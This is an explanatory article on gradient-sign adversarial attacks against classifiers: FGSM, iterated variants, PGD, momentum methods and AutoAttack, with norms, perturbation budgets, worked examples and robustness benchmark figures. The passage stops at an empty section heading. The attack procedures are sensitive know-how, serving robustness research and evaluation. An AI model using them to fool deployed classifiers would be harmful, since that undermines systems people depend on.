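# Gradient-sign attacks on input features, and how the perturbation size depends on input dimension

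## What is perturbed, and how the size of a change is measured

A gradient-sign attack causes a machine-learning model to make a mistake by changing its input very slightly. The attacker moves every number in the input up or down by the same small amount, whichever increases the model's error. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), dates from 2014 and takes a single step. Its best-known successor, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the input back within the permitted range of change if it has moved outside it.

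These attacks depend on how many numbers the attacker can change, because many small changes add up in the model's output. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, and changing them all by amounts no viewer would notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Many systems base their decision on a much shorter vector, often a few hundred numbers that a separate network has computed from the image. An attacker who edits that vector usually has to change each number more, relative to how much it normally varies. Comparing the two cases requires care with units, because a change that is small for a pixel may not be small for a computed feature.

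### Scores, margins and gradients

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest one. With two classes, a single score is enough, and the classifier picks the first class if the score is above zero and the second if it is below. For example, a linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a constant of −0.5 gives the input (0.6, 0.5, 0.2) a score of 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3, so it picks the first class. The margin is the distance from the score to the value at which the decision changes, which is 0.3 in this example. With more than two classes, the margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest.

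Training uses a second quantity, the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. When the first of two classes is correct, a common loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score. At s = 0.3, the loss is about 0.55.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a set of numbers gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number rises. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, adjusting them to lower the loss while the input stays fixed. An attack instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to find changes that raise the loss. In the linear example, the score's gradient with respect to the input is the weight vector, so an attacker who wants a lower score reduces the first and third input numbers and increases the second. Changing each by 0.1 cuts the score by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35, from 0.3 to −0.05, which flips the decision and raises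 the loss to 0.72.

### Three ways to measure a change

The attacker's perturbation budget ε (epsilon) is the largest change an experiment allows. Stating it requires a norm, a rule for turning a list of changes into one size. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the L1 norm is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. For the change (2, −3, 6), the L∞ norm is 6, the L2 norm is √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7, and the L1 norm is 11.

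The input dimension d is the number of coordinates the attacker can change. A gradient-sign step changes each of these coordinates by exactly ε, up or down. Its L∞ norm is therefore ε for any d, while its L2 norm is √(dε²) = ε√d.

| Change | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε in each of 3 coordinates | ε | 1.7ε | 3ε |
| ε in each of 400 coordinates | ε | 20ε | 400ε |
| ε in each of 150,528 coordinates | ε | 388ε | 150,528ε |

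Keeping the same L2 budget while moving to larger images therefore shrinks the allowance per pixel. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by setting the budget for an Lp attack to ε∞ · d^(1/p), where ε∞ is a fixed amount per coordinate and the factor for L2 is again √d. The paper shows that this rule also preserves the average ratio of image length to perturbation length across dimensions.

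For a linear classifier, the size of the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary is the margin divided by a norm of the weights. This is the L1 norm for an L∞ budget and the L2 norm for an L2 budget. The example classifier has a margin of 0.3 and weights with an L1 norm of 3.5, so any L∞ budget above 0.3 / 3.5 ≈ 0.086 can flip the decision. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) gives the multi-class version, which divides the gap between two classes' scores by the norm of the difference between their weight vectors.

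No such formula exists for a deep network. Computing the exact distance is intractable, so researchers use the distance to the nearest adversarial example a search can find. The margin can sometimes be used as a proxy for this distance. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the two on models that had undergone adversarial training, meaning training on inputs perturbed against the model's current parameters. On two datasets of small images, ranking inputs by margin gave mostly the same order as ranking them by estimated distance, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86, though the agreement was poor for two of the models.

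Raw margins can't be compared between models, because multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any decision. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this arbitrary scale by dividing the margin by the largest drop that the gradient predicts within the budget. In the linear example with ε = 0.1, the result is 0.3 / 0.35 = 0.86. A value below one means the predicted drop is enough to change the answer.

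### Discovery

Attacks on classifiers are older than the term "adversarial example". Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to work from 2004 on fooling linear spam filters with a few changes to an email. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), which first appeared in 2013, used gradients to attack support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the current term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the change with the smallest L2 norm that would make an image network output a chosen wrong label while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. They ran the L-BFGS optimiser repeatedly on each image to balance the size of the change against the loss, and found adversarial examples for every network they studied. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, changes with a root mean square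 of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left 51% of the digits correctly classified. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the repeated optimisation with one gradient computation and one step of size ε along the gradient's sign.

### Pixels and embeddings

Digital images commonly store each colour value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart, or about 0.004. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a reasonable classifier should not change its answer because of a difference that a sensor or file format would discard. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, showed that real models fall short of this standard by making Inception v3, an image classifier, err when only the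 lowest-order bit of each pixel was changed.

People can also judge the size of a change to an image by eye, though only roughly. Carlini and Wagner accept that no norm matches human perception perfectly. An L∞ limit is still easy to interpret, because it caps the change to each pixel.

An embedding is the vector of numbers that a network, called the encoder, produces to represent an input. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives two practical reasons for limiting perturbations: keeping the input valid and keeping the manipulation undetected. For pixels, these reasons lead to a range from 0 to 1 and a small ε. They don't translate directly into limits for embeddings, which usually have no fixed range and no viewer, so someone has to choose a limit on other grounds.

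The scale of an embedding is also arbitrary. Multiplying every coordinate by ten and dividing the weights of the classifier that reads it by ten leaves every decision unchanged, but a perturbation of fixed size then has a tenth of the effect. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this effect when they tried adversarial training on hidden layers. Networks whose hidden activations had no upper limit learned to make them very large, which made the added perturbations relatively small.

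An L∞ budget on embeddings depends on a choice of axes that may have little significance. Each pixel coordinate is a separate colour reading, so a limit per coordinate has a physical meaning. In a learned representation, however, Szegedy and colleagues found random directions to be as interpretable as individual units. Rotating an embedding preserves the L2 length of a change but generally alters its L∞ norm. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the change (1, 1) into about (1.41, 0), which raises its L∞ norm from 1 to about 1.41.

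Some studies measure the outcome without looking at changes in individual coordinates. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), on chest X-rays, compares the embeddings of clean and perturbed images by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a large change along the original direction leaves it at 1. The study also measures how well the classifier still separates the true disease labels.

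### Where the attacker can act

A system that classifies embeddings has two trained parts, an encoder and a small classifier, called the head, that classifies the encoder's output. Huang and colleagues evaluated 42 such systems. For each one, they froze a pretrained encoder and trained a linear head on 100 classes of images. An attacker can make changes at two points in such a system.

```
raw input  -->  encoder  -->  embedding  -->  head  -->  decision
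    ^                             ^
    |                             |
input-space attack       feature-space attack
```

A feature-space attack changes the embedding directly, whether or not any real input would produce the result. An input-space attack changes the raw image, sound or text, and affects the embedding only through the encoder. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury et al., 2019) formalises this distinction and calls the input space the "problem space". According to the paper, the main difficulty is finding an object that has the desired feature vector. A neural encoder is rarely invertible but usually differentiable, so the attacker can propagate the gradient back through it to the pixels. For software, the mapping from a program to its features is typically neither invertible nor differentiable, so the attacker has to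 search among edits that keep the program working.

Names for these attacks vary. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes changing an image's pixels, within an Lp limit, to bring its embedding close to that of a chosen target image. This is an input-space attack because the attacker changes only pixels. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) uses "embedding-space attack" for an attack that likewise perturbs the input to shift its embedding.

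The distinction affects how much a result proves about real attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that research often tacitly assumes that the attacker can edit the model's input features. For an image classifier, these are pixels, which an attacker may well control. If the same code is applied to a head alone, the input features are embeddings, which an outsider may be unable to set. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) calls an attack realizable only if the model would accept the perturbed input. If an attacker could not produce a representation change, the paper reports it only as an upper bound.

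An attacker's knowledge of the model is specified separately from their access. The usual assumption is a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture and all the trained weights and can therefore compute exact gradients. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if everything about its design is public. White-box knowledge is also less of an advantage than it seems, because someone who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack that, and use the result against the original. For an encoder with a head, a white-box attacker knows both sets of weights, but a real attacker may know only one, for instance when a company builds a private head on a public encoder.

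### What an epsilon means

A perturbation size such as ε = 0.25 can be interpreted only if its norm and units are known. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 as an L∞ limit on MNIST, so each of the 784 pixels could change by up to a quarter of its range, and the whole perturbation could have an L2 length of up to 7. They considered this fair because the digits are nearly black and white and remain readable. Huang and colleagues used 0.25 as an L2 limit on photographs. Spread evenly over 150,528 coordinates, this allows a change of about 0.0006 per coordinate, nearly 400 times smaller than on MNIST.

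| Setting | Norm | Stated ε | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, MNIST, pixels from 0 to 1 | L∞ | 0.25 | a quarter of the pixel range |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, ImageNet, after the model's own conversion | L∞ | 0.007 | one 8-bit level |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, CIFAR-10, preprocessed pixels | L∞ | 0.1 | about a fifth of a standard deviation |
| Huang and colleagues, pixels from 0 to 1 | L2 | 0.25 | about a sixth of a level per coordinate, if d = 150,528 |
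| Huang and colleagues, pixels from 0 to 1 | L∞ | 0.375/255 | three eighths of a level |

Preprocessing accounts for some of the confusion. A change of 0.007 is one level only in the units that the network in question receives; on a scale from 0 to 1, it would be nearly two levels. Writing the budget as a fraction of 255 avoids this, as *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) does with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The smallest L∞ budget in the table allows a change of 0.375 levels, which rounding to whole levels would erase from an ordinary 8-bit image, so an attacker needs access to the decoded numbers and cannot just supply a file.

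A budget also doesn't specify how thoroughly the attacker searches for a perturbation within it. Huang and colleagues found that, at an L2 budget of 0.25, the encoder ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers against a 10-step attack and 8.4% against a 200-step attack.

Dividing ε by the typical spread of a coordinate gives a normalised budget that can be used to compare pixels with features. In the CIFAR-10 row, for example, dividing 0.1 by a standard deviation of about 0.5 gives 0.2. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) does something similar for a text classifier whose feature vector has two blocks, possibly on different scales. It sets each block's budget at 25% of the block's mean absolute feature value. This is only roughly a quarter of the spread, and the approximation fails for features far from zero. If every feature in a block stayed between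 9.9 and 10.1, the rule would allow changes of about 2.5, more than ten times the features' entire range.

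## The fast gradient sign method and its iterated versions

Model losses are curved, but most are close to linear over a short distance. For a linear loss, an attacker can calculate exactly which change of at most ε per input coordinate raises the loss most. FGSM applies this solution in a single step. Its iterated versions apply it repeatedly over shorter distances, where the linear approximation is more accurate.

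### Deriving the step

Let x be the input, y its correct label and J(x, y) the loss, with the model's weights held fixed. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to x. For a small change η (eta),

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + g_d η_d.

The attacker wants to make the sum on the right as large as possible while keeping every |ηᵢ| at or below ε. Because the limit applies to each coordinate separately, each term can reach its maximum independently of the others. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest at ηᵢ = +ε if gᵢ is positive and at ηᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative, and in both cases it contributes ε|gᵢ|. Where gᵢ is zero, the usual convention sign(0) = 0 leaves the coordinate unchanged. Together, these choices give the FGSM formula:

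x_adv = x + ε · sign(g).

The predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. A coordinate with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient because, once one coordinate has changed by ε, changing the others by ε does not increase the L∞ norm. The predicted rise depends on the input dimension because the sum has one term per coordinate.

An L2 limit applies to all the coordinates together, so the attacker should make larger changes where the gradient is larger in magnitude. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the predicted increase in loss, g · η, is at most ‖g‖₂‖η‖₂, and it reaches that value only when η points along g. The best change is therefore ε · g / ‖g‖₂, which raises the loss by a predicted ε‖g‖₂. This version is called the fast gradient method (FGM). Under an L1 limit, the best change alters only the coordinate whose gradient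 is largest in magnitude.

Published formulas do not always distinguish these cases. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) give the FGSM update as x + ε · g, without the sign, in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. Taken literally, that step has no fixed size in any norm, because its size depends on how steep the loss is at x.

### A classifier with four inputs

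Take a logistic classifier with weights (1.5, −2, 0.5, 1) and a constant of −0.2. It gives the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4) a score of 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.9. The probability of the first class is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.9)) = 0.71, and if that class is correct, the loss is 0.34. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.71) = −0.29 times the weight vector. With ε = 0.2, the attack proceeds as follows:

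| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Input before | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.43 | 0.58 | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| Change | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Input after | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Effect on the score | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The score falls by 1.0 to −0.1, so the classifier picks the second class. The probability of the first class drops to 0.48 and the loss rises to 0.74. The linear approximation predicted a loss of only 0.63 because the logistic loss curves upwards. Even so, no other change within the limit would raise the loss further, because a lower score always means a higher loss and this change lowers the score as much as possible. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore describe FGSM as exact for logistic regression. On their own logistic classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with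 ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

The same example shows why the step has to match the norm. If the attacker moves along the gradient within the L∞ limit of 0.2, the second coordinate reaches the limit first because it has the largest weight, and the full change is (−0.15, +0.2, −0.05, −0.1). This lowers the score by only 0.75, to 0.15, so the attack fails. Under an L2 limit of 0.35, a step along the gradient lowers the score to about −0.06 and flips the decision, while a sign step of the same length changes each coordinate by 0.175 and leaves the score at 0.025.

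### Attacking an image and attacking a feature vector

For an image, the attack has to respect the valid range of pixel values and any rescaling the network applies to them. Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, implements it roughly as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Propagate the loss backwards to get its gradient with respect to the input.
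3. If the network receives rescaled pixels, convert them back to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Add ε to each value with a positive gradient and subtract ε from each value with a negative one.
5. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Rescale the image as before and classify it.

Step 3 keeps ε in pixel units. The tutorial's network divides MNIST pixels by a standard deviation of 0.3081, so adding 0.1 to the rescaled values would change the original pixels by only 0.03. The clipping in step 5 removes part of the perturbation, because a black pixel is already at 0 and can't be darkened. On the tutorial's small convolutional network, accuracy falls from 98.73% without an attack to 90.59% at ε = 0.1, 55.79% at 0.2 and 16.54% at 0.3.

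For a feature vector, the attacker can take the gradient through the head alone, but something else has to replace the clipping:

1. Compute the embedding of an ordinary input.
2. Compute the head's loss for the correct label and its gradient with respect to the embedding.
3. Choose a limit εᵢ for each coordinate, such as a fixed fraction of its standard deviation over ordinary data.
4. Move each coordinate by εᵢ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
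5. Restore any property that the encoder guarantees.
6. Classify the result with the head.

Separate limits don't change the derivation, because each term of the sum still reaches its maximum independently. Step 5 depends on the encoder. If the encoder's last operation replaces negative numbers with zero, the attacker does the same to the perturbed vector. If the encoder scales every embedding to length 1, the attacker rescales the perturbed vector to length 1 and then has to measure the change again, because rescaling changes every coordinate. If the encoder does neither, the attacker can clip each coordinate to the range seen in training data or skip clipping.

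Both procedures are untargeted: any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t and lowers the loss for that class, which reverses the sign of the step:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, t)).

The targeted and untargeted steps are identical when there are two classes, but they can differ greatly when there are many. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that an untargeted attack on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with many similar classes, may only cause the network to misclassify one breed of sled dog as another. They therefore also targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which produces errors such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

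### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM and tested it on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The models they tested included a softmax classifier, which is a linear model with one score per class, and maxout networks, which are deeper models in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence in errors |
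|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The deeper MNIST network made fewer mistakes than the linear model but was more confident in them. Averaging the outputs of twelve separately trained maxout networks didn't help much. The error was 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole group and 87.9% when it used the gradient of a single member. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points, did better, making errors on 55.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 1.2%.

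These figures are for particular networks of that period. At the same ε of 0.25, Inkawhich's network, which had no defence, still classified 32.54% of the digits correctly, about three times the maxout network's share.

The paper's best-known illustration uses a much smaller perturbation on a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, recognises correctly. Adding 0.007 times the sign of the gradient makes the network label the picture a gibbon, though the two versions look the same to a viewer. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 is one 8-bit level, which is about the smallest change to every pixel that an 8-bit image file can store. This one example doesn't show how often such a small change succeeds.

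### Why one long step can miss

FGSM uses the gradient at the starting point to choose a direction and then moves the full distance ε. If the loss curves along the way, the attack can pass over a region where the model fails. Suppose a classifier has a single input coordinate, and changing it by t gives a score of 0.2 − 2t + 4t². The classifier is right as long as the score is positive. At t = 0, the score falls as t rises, so with ε = 0.5 FGSM moves to t = 0.5. The score there is 0.2 − 1 + 1 = 0.2, the same as at the start. An evaluator relying on FGSM would conclude that the classifier withstands changes of up to 0.5, although it fails for every t between 0.14 and 0.36.

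With steps of 0.1, the attacker moves to 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3, recomputing the gradient each time. At 0.3 the slope has changed sign, so the next step returns to 0.2. The score is −0.04 at both 0.2 and 0.3, and the attack has succeeded.

Larger networks have the same weakness. Kurakin and his co-authors attacked Inception v3 using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and budgets from 2 to 128 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budget, but increasing ε to 32 lowered it little further. Accuracy approached zero only near ε = 128, where the perturbation makes images unrecognisable to people. The plateau reflects a limit of the one-step search, not growing resistance in the network, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change. With the same budgets, repeated small steps fooled the network more often until ε reached about 48.

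The gap between FGSM and its iterated versions depends on the perturbation size ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that for small ε, the loss is often linear enough that FGSM produces adversarial examples close to those found by a longer search. As ε grew, successful perturbations had less in common with the initial gradient, and some pointed against it.

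### The basic iterative method and PGD

Kurakin and colleagues' remedy was the basic iterative method (BIM), which other papers call I-FGSM. The attacker starts at the original image and repeats a sign step of size α, smaller than ε, with a fresh gradient each time:

x_(k+1) = Clip(x_k + α · sign(∇ₓ J(x_k, y))).

The clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. With ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, a pixel that starts at 100 can take any value from 92 to 108, and one that starts at 3 can take any value from 0 to 11. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one level per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They chose this rule to let the image reach the edge of the allowed region while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

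BIM always starts from the same point, so repeating it gives the same answer, even if a better one exists elsewhere in the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget and can repeat the search from several such points. The name PGD now usually refers to this attack. Under an L∞ limit, the two methods differ only in their starting point, because projecting onto the allowed region means clipping each coordinate. For other norms, both parts of the update change. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general form: step in the steepest direction for the chosen norm, then return to the nearest permitted point. Under an L2 limit, the attack steps along the normalised gradient and shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

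PGD finds more failures with more steps and more starting points. Mądry and colleagues tested two adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, their network classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under a single 40-step PGD run. Running 100 steps from 20 starting points reduced it to 89.3%. The gap can be far larger for a network trained on FGSM examples at a large ε, which may withstand FGSM but have no resistance to PGD.

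Longer runs may do better partly because they let each pixel move farther. In the MNIST setting, 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the permitted interval is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts near one end can't reach the other.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at widely separated points with very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no other attack using only the loss gradient would find points with much higher loss. This made PGD a natural standard for testing defences, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

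### Momentum and attacks that transfer

Perturbations found by iteration often transfer poorly from a substitute model to the original. The more closely a perturbation follows the substitute's loss, the more it can depend on details that the original model doesn't share.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) addresses this with a method known as MI-FGSM. At each step, the attacker divides the current gradient by its L1 norm and adds it to a running total:

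m_(k+1) = μ · m_k + g_k / ‖g_k‖₁.

The attacker then steps along the sign of this total instead of the sign of the latest gradient. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total to keep, and with μ = 0 the method reduces to iterated FGSM. Suppose one coordinate has successive normalised gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4. Iterated FGSM moves it up, down and up again. With μ = 1, the running totals are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, so the coordinate moves up all three times. The path is steadier and less likely to stop at a poor local maximum, and the paper reports that the examples still transfer to other models as the number of steps grows. Combined with an attack on several models at once, the method won both the targeted and the untargeted attack competitions at NIPS 2017, according to Papernot and colleagues.

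Later variants have the same aim. NI-FGSM uses Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current point. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) instead varies the input during the attack.

A transferred attack is a weak test of a model whose weights are available. Mądry and colleagues used 7-step PGD to attack their CIFAR-10 network both directly and with examples made on an independently trained copy. The network's accuracy was 50.0% under the direct attack and 64.2% under the transferred one. Examples made on a copy without adversarial training had little effect, leaving accuracy at 86.0%.

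### Automatic step sizes and AutoAttack

PGD requires its user to make several choices, and poor ones make a model look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies the fixed step size and the usual loss function as causes of this problem.

The one-coordinate classifier above shows the step-size problem. With a fixed step of 0.4, the attacker moves from t = 0 to t = 0.4, where the score is 0.04 and the slope has reversed, and then returns to 0. The search alternates between these two points however many iterations it runs, so it never reaches the region where the classifier fails. If the attacker starts again from t = 0.4 and halves the step to 0.2, the search reaches t = 0.2, where the classifier gives a wrong answer.

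Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) automates that correction. It starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted region, and checks its progress at set iterations. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss found has not increased since. After each reduction, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

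Cross-entropy, the usual loss function, can make the attack fail when a model is extremely confident. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Multiplying the weights and constant of the four-coordinate classifier by 1,000 doesn't change its decisions, but its score for the example input rises to 900, and the factor multiplying the weights in the gradient shrinks from 0.29 to about 10^(−391). Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds this factor to zero, so the sign of every coordinate of the gradient is zero and the attack leaves the input unchanged. The classifier appears immune, although the same small change to the input still defeats it. Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its gradient vanished in nearly every coordinate, and dividing the model's scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

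The replacement, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), subtracts the highest score among the other classes from the correct class's score, divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall, and negates the result. For scores of 5, 3 and 1 with the first class correct, it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Scores of 50, 30 and 10 give the same value. Because the formula uses a third score, it can't be applied to a classifier with only two classes.

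On average, changing the loss lowered accuracy more than changing the step rule. Across 43 models with defences against L∞ attacks, average accuracy was 54.84% under the strongest fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD with DLR.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with preset parameters, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of APGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a targeted form of the DLR loss aimed at nine wrong classes. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's output, which it queries up to 5,000 times, so a defence that only corrupts gradients doesn't stop it. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and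 for 13 models it was more than 10 percentage points lower.

### Budgets and results in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack became the standard test through RobustBench, a public leaderboard with fixed datasets and perturbation budgets. RobustBench reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. In an early version of the leaderboard, from late 2020, an undefended network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images had a robust accuracy of 0.00% at ε = 8/255, while the leading model reached 65.87%. The method of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, slightly below the 45.8% they had measured with 20-step PGD.

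*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results for all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench lists in July 2026. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Number of models | Average robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% | 95.51% |
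| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The best results all come from MeanSparse, a 2024 method, and the leaderboard contains no newer models. These are the best standardised figures available in mid-2026, but current methods may be able to do better. The two CIFAR-10 rows also allow perturbations of different sizes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so a full sign step of 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5.

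Individual papers still report the older attacks alongside AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) follows a typical protocol for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a 30-step attack based on Carlini and Wagner's loss, and AutoAttack, with a perturbation size of 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

Even AutoAttack can't prove that no failures exist beyond those it finds, so the 75.28% on CIFAR-10 is an upper limit on the share of images that the model would classify correctly against every possible perturbation within the budget. *RobustBench*, the paper describing the leaderboard, invites researchers to submit attacks designed for a specific defence, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that it overestimated the defence's robustness.

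Robust accuracy also falls quickly as the perturbation budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for PGD-based adversarial training of a relatively small PreactResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

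## Why the same step does more damage when there are more coordinates

A gradient-sign attack changes a score by a sum with one term per coordinate, so a longer input adds more terms. How fast the sum grows with the input dimension depends on the size of the weights. The calculation is short for a linear classifier, and much of it also applies to untrained deep networks.

### The smallest step that changes a linear decision

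For a linear score f(x) with weight vector w, the FGSM step shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, the most that any change within the L∞ budget can achieve. The smallest successful step is therefore the margin |f(x)| divided by the L1 norm of the weights:

ε_min = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁.

The four-input classifier attacked earlier had a margin of 0.9 and weights with an L1 norm of 5, so the smallest successful step was 0.9/5 = 0.18. The attack used ε = 0.2, slightly more than necessary.

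*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) gives the condition for any Lq budget. An attack exists exactly when ε times the dual norm of the weights is at least the margin. The dual norm is the Lr norm, with 1/q + 1/r = 1. For the four-input classifier, the smallest successful change has an L2 norm of 0.9/2.74 = 0.33 and an L1 norm of 0.9/2 = 0.45. The condition applies to each example separately and requires no assumption about the data.

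With several classes, the gap between the scores of the correct class y and a wrong class j replaces the margin, the difference between their weight vectors replaces w, and the easiest wrong class sets the smallest step:

ε_min = min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_y − w_j‖₁.

An attacker can sometimes reach a lower-scoring class with a smaller perturbation than the runner-up requires. Suppose the correct class scores 2.0 and two wrong classes score 1.8 and 1.1. If their weight differences from the correct class have L1 norms of 1 and 7.5, respectively, the attacker needs ε = 0.2 to reach the runner-up and 0.12 to reach the lowest-scoring class.

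With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient in FGSM adds up the weight differences for all the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities. The step is therefore a compromise between those classes rather than a step toward the easiest one, and it may need a larger ε than the formula gives. As Goodfellow and colleagues note, a single perturbation usually can't align with every class's weights at once, so assuming the attacker can shift each class's score independently overestimates the damage.

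### Linear growth and square-root growth

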